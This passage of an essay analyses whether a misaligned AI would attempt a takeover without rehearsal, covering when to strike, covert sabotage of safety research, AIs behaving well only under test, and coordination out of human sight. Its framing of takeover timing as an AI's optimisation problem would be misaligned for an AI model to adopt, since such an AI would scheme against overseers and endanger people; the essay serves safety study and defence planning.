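With a 5% yearly risk, the AI's best option is to wait five years and act on a plan that works 80% of the time. With a 20% yearly risk, it should act after three years, when the plan works 65% of the time. With a 70% yearly risk, it should act at once, even though the plan will probably fail.

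Safeguards already in place therefore discourage the AI by lowering the chance that an attempt would work now, but safeguards planned for next year may make it act sooner by lowering the value of waiting. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today and expects a 30% chance next year, with even odds of still having the opportunity by then. Waiting gives it a 15% chance overall, so it waits. If it learns that new security will cut next year's 30% to 15%, waiting gives it only 7.5%, so it acts now.

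Commenters on Carlsmith's essay disagree about how good the peaceful alternative would be for an AI. One argues that an AI could sell its services and buy what it wants, while a war would be costly and might end with people shutting it down. The commenter adds that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink too. Another expects AIs to share almost none of our values, and so to place almost no value on anything we would call benign. This disagreement matters at least as much as the plan's reliability, because it could move the chance of success at which an AI would act from 60% to 10%.

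People could try to make the alternative to a takeover attempt better. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AIs that have secret aims if they admit this and stop sabotaging safety work. The AI company would give the money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The proposal is mainly for early systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Even a modest offer could be worth more to such an AI than that chance. If it values significant control at 1 and the payment at 0.05, and thinks there is an even chance that people will pay, the deal is worth 0.025, compared with at most about 0.01 for the takeover attempt. Redwood Research sees the AI's doubts about whether people would keep their promises as the main obstacle.

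An AI that never attempts a takeover can still do harm. The proposal opens with a story in which an AI in 2028 finds security holes in its data centre, but none offers a good enough route to power to justify the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages safety research instead, and a more capable successor later takes over. The rehearsal dilemma affects small acts of sabotage much less, because the AI can repeat them and a failure may look like an ordinary mistake. But they help the first AI only if its successor shares its goals or rewards it. Redwood Research thinks the AI would have trouble ensuring this, because it would have to control its successor's goals in secret, when its developers had failed to control its own goals even while working openly.

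### Whether AI systems know their own chances

An AI would decide whether to act based on its own estimate of its chance of success, which may be far from the true chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether they would complete tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. If an AI made the same error about a takeover, and was willing to act on any plan it thought had at least a 60% chance of success, it would go ahead with a plan that had a 22% chance.

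In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how such errors affect decisions. They offered language models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. With *S* at 1, *F* at −1 and *W* at 0, the threshold is 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one.

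On average, every model estimated its chance of success at above 50%, even after repeated failures. The models' decisions were roughly rational given these estimates, so their bad choices came mainly from overconfidence. Some models learned to be more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, while GPT-4.1's acceptance rate had hardly changed. Claude's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, which suggests that it was reluctant to take risks. An AI with the same reluctance would need better odds than the formula requires before attempting a takeover.

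Claude Sonnet 3.5 could learn from failed contracts, but an AI planning a takeover could learn caution only from its failures at other work.

In a separate test with longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. An AI with this tendency might not abort a plan even if it could.

We can't infer from these results how well a future AI would judge its chances. Barkan and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they warn that this ability could improve rapidly. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate predictions by telling agents to look for faults in the work, which an AI could also do with its own plan. But there is no record of takeovers to train an AI on, whereas developers can train it to judge its programming well by showing it thousands of results.

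### Why the first to act has probably overestimated its chances

Even if AIs judged their chances correctly on average, the first one to attempt a takeover would probably have overestimated its own. This is similar to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where each bidder has only a partial idea of what the item is worth, and the one with the most overoptimistic estimate wins (Armstrong 2016).

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a related problem in groups where any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. AIs with selfish goals would face the same problem if any of them could start a takeover alone.

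Suppose several AIs each have a plan that works 30% of the time, and each will act only if it thinks its chance is above 60%. If they knew the truth, none of them would act. But suppose their estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An AI acts by mistake if its estimate is more than two standard deviations too high:

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one acts |
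|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 100 | 90% |

The AI that acts thinks it will probably win, but it has only a 30% chance.

This differs from the optimizer's curse, in which one AI compares many plans and overrates the one with the highest score. Here, each AI might have considered only one plan. Both could happen together, and the first AI to act would then have overrated its plan for two reasons.

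The same selection effect applies to timing. Suppose 20 AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare, the correct answer is ten years, and their errors have a standard deviation of two years. On average, the first to act will do so after a little over six years.

A bidder who knows about the winner's curse can bid less, and an AI could similarly demand a higher estimate before acting. In the example with 100 AIs, each would have to wait for an estimate of about 79% to bring the chance that any of them acts down to 5%. This works only if nearly all of them are this careful, because any that aren't are likely to act first.

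The effect would be weaker if few of the AIs wanted to take over, or if they were copies of one model. If all 100 made the same error, the chance that any of them acted would be 2.3%, the same as for one AI. But AIs also differ in how much they value waiting, so the first to act would tend to be the one with the least to lose.

### Failed attempts as warning shots

A *warning shot* is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger. Some people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity expect several warning shots. They argue that many flawed AIs will exist before any AI can take over reliably, and that some will overestimate their abilities and try. They expect these attempts to fail and to frighten governments into imposing restrictions that stop more capable AIs from succeeding later.

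One objection is that developers would already have removed most flaws from any AI capable of a serious attempt. But *The bullseye framework* argues that they might leave flaws that don't affect the AI's ordinary work.

AI might also improve too quickly for many takeover attempts to fail before one succeeds. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and one of the best players in the world five months later. If the chance of a successful takeover rose from 5% to 90% that quickly, few AIs would have a tempting but unreliable plan. But AlphaGo improved by playing millions of games against itself, and an AI couldn't practise a takeover that way without an accurate simulation of people.

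People may not respond well to a warning. Yudkowsky's colleague Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argues that COVID-19 was a warning about dangerous pandemics, and that governments still did too little to prevent worse ones. He considers the reply that this is only one example and that governments may handle some dangers better, with the ban on biological weapons as a possible success. Given that reply, he sees perhaps a 10% hope that governments would act sensibly on AI.

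Later events in virology support both sides. In *gain-of-function* research, scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The virologist Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that progress against dangerous research of this kind took 13 years and finally came through an executive order from President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. So governments may eventually respond to a danger, but a delay of years would be very dangerous if AI kept improving in the meantime.

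AI companies moved faster after the break-ins of 2026, pausing some of their training within weeks. Those incidents weren't takeover attempts, and a real attempt would presumably alarm governments much more. A clumsy one might instead persuade people that AIs are too incompetent to be dangerous.

A failed attempt could also provoke other AIs to act. Suppose a second AI has a 40% chance of success and values waiting at 0.6, so it waits. After the first AI fails, people become more alert and the second AI's chance falls to 20%. But if it now expects a search for AIs like itself, waiting might be worth only 0.1, and it would act immediately. Several weak attempts might be easier to defeat than one strong attempt later, but they could also overwhelm defenders who were expecting only one.

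A failed takeover attempt could still be one of the worst disasters in history. An AI might attack power supplies or hospitals and kill many people before anyone stopped it.

### Fewer attempts and more failures

A less reliable plan can lead to fewer attempts, more failed attempts, or both. Imagine 20 separate worlds, each with one AI that wants to take over. The AIs' thresholds are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%, and each acts if it thinks its chance is at least as high as its threshold. The table shows what would happen on average:

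| Plan's true chance of working | Chance the AIs believe they have | Attempts | Failures | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If the lack of a rehearsal cuts a plan's reliability from 90% to 30%, and the AIs know this, successful takeovers fall from about 16 to about 2, but failed attempts more than double. If the AIs instead believe their chance is 60%, successes and failures are both twice as common as when they know the true figure. Attempts are rare only when plans are very unreliable and the AIs recognise this.

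## Defenders also face a first attempt

A takeover attempt would be new to the people it targeted as well as to the AI. No government, army or power company has ever had to stop one, so their defence would be unrehearsed too.

### France in May 1940

Yudkowsky looks at the problem from the defenders' side in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published on 4 May 2026. One of his examples is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France began building in 1929 using what its generals had learned in the First World War. He thinks the Line would easily have held in that war. But in 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which the Line didn't cover. In Yudkowsky's view, everything France had tried before the war, including the forts and the army reforms, amounted to a single attempt.

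His account is broadly right, but he overstates how much of the border the Line covered when he says it protected France's borders with countries that Germany might invade first. The historian Kevin Passmore writes in *What Was The Maginot Line?* that the strong forts ran from near Luxembourg to the Rhine, and that a later programme fortified only a few key points further north. The French high command sent the best Allied troops into Belgium to meet what it thought was the main attack. It considered Sedan, at the edge of the Ardennes, safe behind the forest and the river Meuse, so the defences there were meant only to delay an enemy until reinforcements came. German infantry crossed the river at Sedan and two other places on 13 May, and tanks then drove to the Channel and cut off the troops in Belgium.

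The forts did much of their job. History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review* reports Passmore's view that they blocked the easiest routes to Paris, Alsace and Nice. The main failure was the forecast of where the Germans would go, which had been correct a few months earlier. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, quoted in Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), says the first three drafts of the German plan, written between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack through Belgium. The Germans then changed the plan. Defenders who simulate an attacker have the same difficulty as a plotter who simulates a government, because the other side can do something new.

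France had some warning. In a 1938 exercise, General André-Gaston Prételat calculated that German troops could reach the Meuse in 60 hours, about as long as they later took. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, a member of parliament, Pierre Taittinger, inspected the defences at Sedan in March 1940 and reported to the army's commander that they were inadequate.

The attackers had also rehearsed to some extent. German staff officers had war-gamed the attack, and a French army journal, Armée de Terre (2019), notes that the campaign in Poland had given German forces useful practice. Even so, the historian Geoffrey Wawro, interviewed in *Success of the German Army*, calls the victory "almost accidental". One success isn't enough to show that the plan had a good chance of working.

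A successful first strike may not decide the conflict. *Clausewitz as Counterpuncher* gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which provoked an international response that eventually brought down Saddam Hussein. Kuwait couldn't save itself, but countries outside Iraq's reach had time to organise. An AI that had overpowered one government would likewise have to deal with all the others.

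### When neither side has practised

Attackers and defenders both get only one try in a war, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that a single contest between intelligent opponents pushes the odds towards 50%. Lack of practice has a similar effect because it makes both sides perform more erratically.

Suppose each side gets a score for its performance, and the higher score wins. The attackers score one point lower on average. If both sides have practised and each side's score has a standard deviation of half a point, the attackers win 8% of the time. If neither has practised and the standard deviation is two points, they win 36% of the time. For attackers who score one point higher on average, the same change cuts the chance of winning from 92% to 64%. So an AI weaker than its opponents would benefit if they were as inexperienced as it was.

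Practice usually also improves a side's average score. If two unpractised sides are equally good, each has an even chance of winning. If only the defenders practise, and become one point better on average as well as more consistent, the attackers' chance falls to 31%.

### The symmetry challenge

*Alignment* means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Many people who fear a takeover think developers can't get alignment right without repeated trials, and some sceptics think the same about an AI attempting a takeover. Both groups should explain why one task would need repeated trials and the other wouldn't.

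It is consistent to doubt both. A takeover happens only if alignment fails and the attack succeeds, so a general distrust of first attempts makes one of these more likely and the other less likely. Suppose alignment and takeover each work the first time with the same probability *r*, and every AI with the wrong goals attacks immediately. The chance of a successful takeover is then

(1 − *r*) × *r*

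which is never more than 25%. But developers keep building new AIs, and each generation brings another contest. The table shows the chance of at least one successful takeover, first for a single generation and then over five:

| Chance that a first attempt works (*r*) | One generation | Five generations, nobody learns | Five generations, danger halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 9% | 38% | 16% |
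| 50% | 25% | 76% | 41% |

Someone who is equally sceptical about both tasks should therefore expect people to survive the first contest, but can't be confident about later ones unless people learn quickly. AIs that wait for a better opportunity would make learning harder, because people would have no failed attack to study.

### Why a takeover might be the easier task

Alignment and takeover are probably not equally hard. Yudkowsky's most direct answer to the challenge is that people would do the alignment, while something vastly smarter would carry out the takeover. A large enough difference in ability could make up for a lack of practice. This argument is more convincing for a superintelligence than for the first AI that thinks it might win.

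The two tasks may also leave different amounts of room for error. One commenter on the essay says that to win a war, "you merely need to botch it less than the other guy", whereas space travel is hard even with no opponent. On this view, alignment is more like building a space probe, while an AI could make many mistakes in a takeover and still succeed if its opponents made more. But parts of a takeover resemble space travel too, since people's mistakes wouldn't help an AI whose machines can't keep the electricity on.

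The two sides may also differ in how much they know about each other. AIs have enormous records of human behaviour to learn from, while Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand what happens inside their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. A real spacecraft doesn't try to work out whether it is being tested, but an AI may recognise a test and behave well only for that reason. A commenter compares this to a spacecraft whose software has an "is_test" setting. Engineers must switch it on for every test and off for the real flight, and they can't read the code that depends on it.

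Developers have a great advantage because they can copy an AI and rerun it from the same point with one detail changed. Anthropic did this after Mythos 5 attacked real computers. Nobody can do this with a government, so although an AI has much more data about people in general, it can't repeat an experiment on the particular people it has to defeat.

Finally, alignment may have to work many times, while a takeover has to work only once. One commenter would give people about a two-thirds chance of getting through a single critical try if ordinary overoptimism were the only other problem. If there were two such tries and they were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 56% (1 − (2/3)²). The commenter expects several critical tries because each generation of AIs may help build the next.

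### Whether weaker AIs offer enough practice

The sceptics' best answer is that people can practise alignment on AIs too weak to take over. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that experiments and failures before any critical try will teach people a great deal. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it beforehand.

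Yudkowsky denies the second claim in a 2026 essay. He writes that NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, but not enough to save Mars Observer. He argues that safe experiments differ from the real situation because they are safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, since a thief can wait for the larger sum. An AI that knows it can't win has a similar reason to behave well.

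Another commenter gives the example of a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere if it were a certain size. Exploding one a tenth as large doesn't make the full-sized one safer. Small trials help only if something in them would reveal the larger danger. In 1946, calculations addressed the risk of ignition, which small trials couldn't rule out, but nobody has a theory of an AI's goals as good as the physics behind those calculations.

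Sam Marks, an AI researcher whom the commenters had quoted, replied that he does expect critical tries. He thinks each new level of AI ability brings some risk of irreversible catastrophe, and that people can substantially reduce this risk by working with weaker systems first. In his view, the size of the reduction depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. He said the essay hadn't changed his mind, because his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how useful this preparation is.

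The central question seems to be whether defenders' methods that worked on one generation of AIs still work on the next, including when the AI believes it could get away with causing harm. Historical analogies can't settle this, and testing it directly would give better evidence. Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in didn't test how the newer models act when they believe they could get away with harm, because they did harm only after saying they were in a simulation.

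If people can learn alignment from weaker AIs, then by the same standard an AI can presumably learn something about takeovers from ordinary work. But its developers could switch it off after a failed takeover, so it might never use what it learned from the failure. People would usually survive a failed attempt at alignment unless the AI also managed to take over. So if takeovers need rehearsals, developers will probably get several tries at alignment.

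Yudkowsky also says that good engineers turn down dangerous projects they don't understand well enough. He means this as advice to people building superintelligence. An equally careful AI would turn down a takeover for the same reason.

### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

Carlsmith argues in "On first critical tries" that having only one try isn't dangerous in itself. Anyone who drinks a bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, which is fine because it almost certainly doesn't. People also succeed at hard things, such as landing on the Moon, on the first try by working up to them in similar conditions with lower stakes.

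For AI, he links the critical try to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and he distinguishes four kinds. They have different consequences for whether anyone gets only one try:

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs. | People depend on that AI's goals. It doesn't need to recruit any other AI. |
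| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and they are able to coordinate. | The attack happens only if all of them join, and they have to agree without people noticing. |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if many AIs sought it within a short period, even without coordinating. | No AI needs a complete plan, and people have little time to correct anything. |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a much longer period. | People can respond to early cases before later ones, so there may be no decisive moment. |

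Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. It is harder to prevent a group of AIs from being able to take over by coordinating, because people may need AIs to guard against other AIs, and the guards might be able to take over if they joined the AIs they were guarding against.

The rehearsal dilemma is probably most serious for such a group. Each AI would have to find out which others would join, and one wrong guess could expose the plan, as it could for officers planning a coup. Preventing AIs from communicating would make this harder, but a war, a natural disaster or one AI's visible attempt could still prompt many others to seek power at the same time. They would have no common plan to rehearse, so the argument from live testing hardly applies to them.

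An AI's chance of taking over would rise gradually from one generation to the next, and people might not know when a critical attempt had begun.

### What defenders can practise openly

Defenders can rehearse openly, whereas a plotter who wanted 29 trials would have to keep all of them secret. Since 2011, North American power companies have practised every two years for attacks on the electricity grid in a joint exercise called GridEx, whose organisers publish the lessons. Governments and AI companies could practise for a takeover attempt in the same way, for example by shutting down a data centre or running essential services without AI, and could invite observers to each exercise.

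One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that very realistic tests, in which the AI doesn't realise it is being tested, would make the real situation less of a first try. The commenter adds that layers of monitoring and backup could keep a mistake from becoming catastrophic, but complains that companies keep much of their evidence about AI safety secret, so outsiders can't check it or learn from it.

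Exercises can also prepare people for the wrong attack. *Trying Not to Lose It* criticises the Allies of 1940 for planning only against Germany's most likely move and neglecting more dangerous ones. If defenders published every detail of an exercise, they would show an AI which attacks they expected. They could keep some details private and vary the scenarios, but an AI that took part might still hold back.

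The people in charge also have to act on the results, which France's commanders failed to do after 1938. The commenter describes several war games at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In these, the AIs told company chiefs that they couldn't reliably make the next generation safe and needed to slow down. The chiefs refused because they feared a rival would get ahead.
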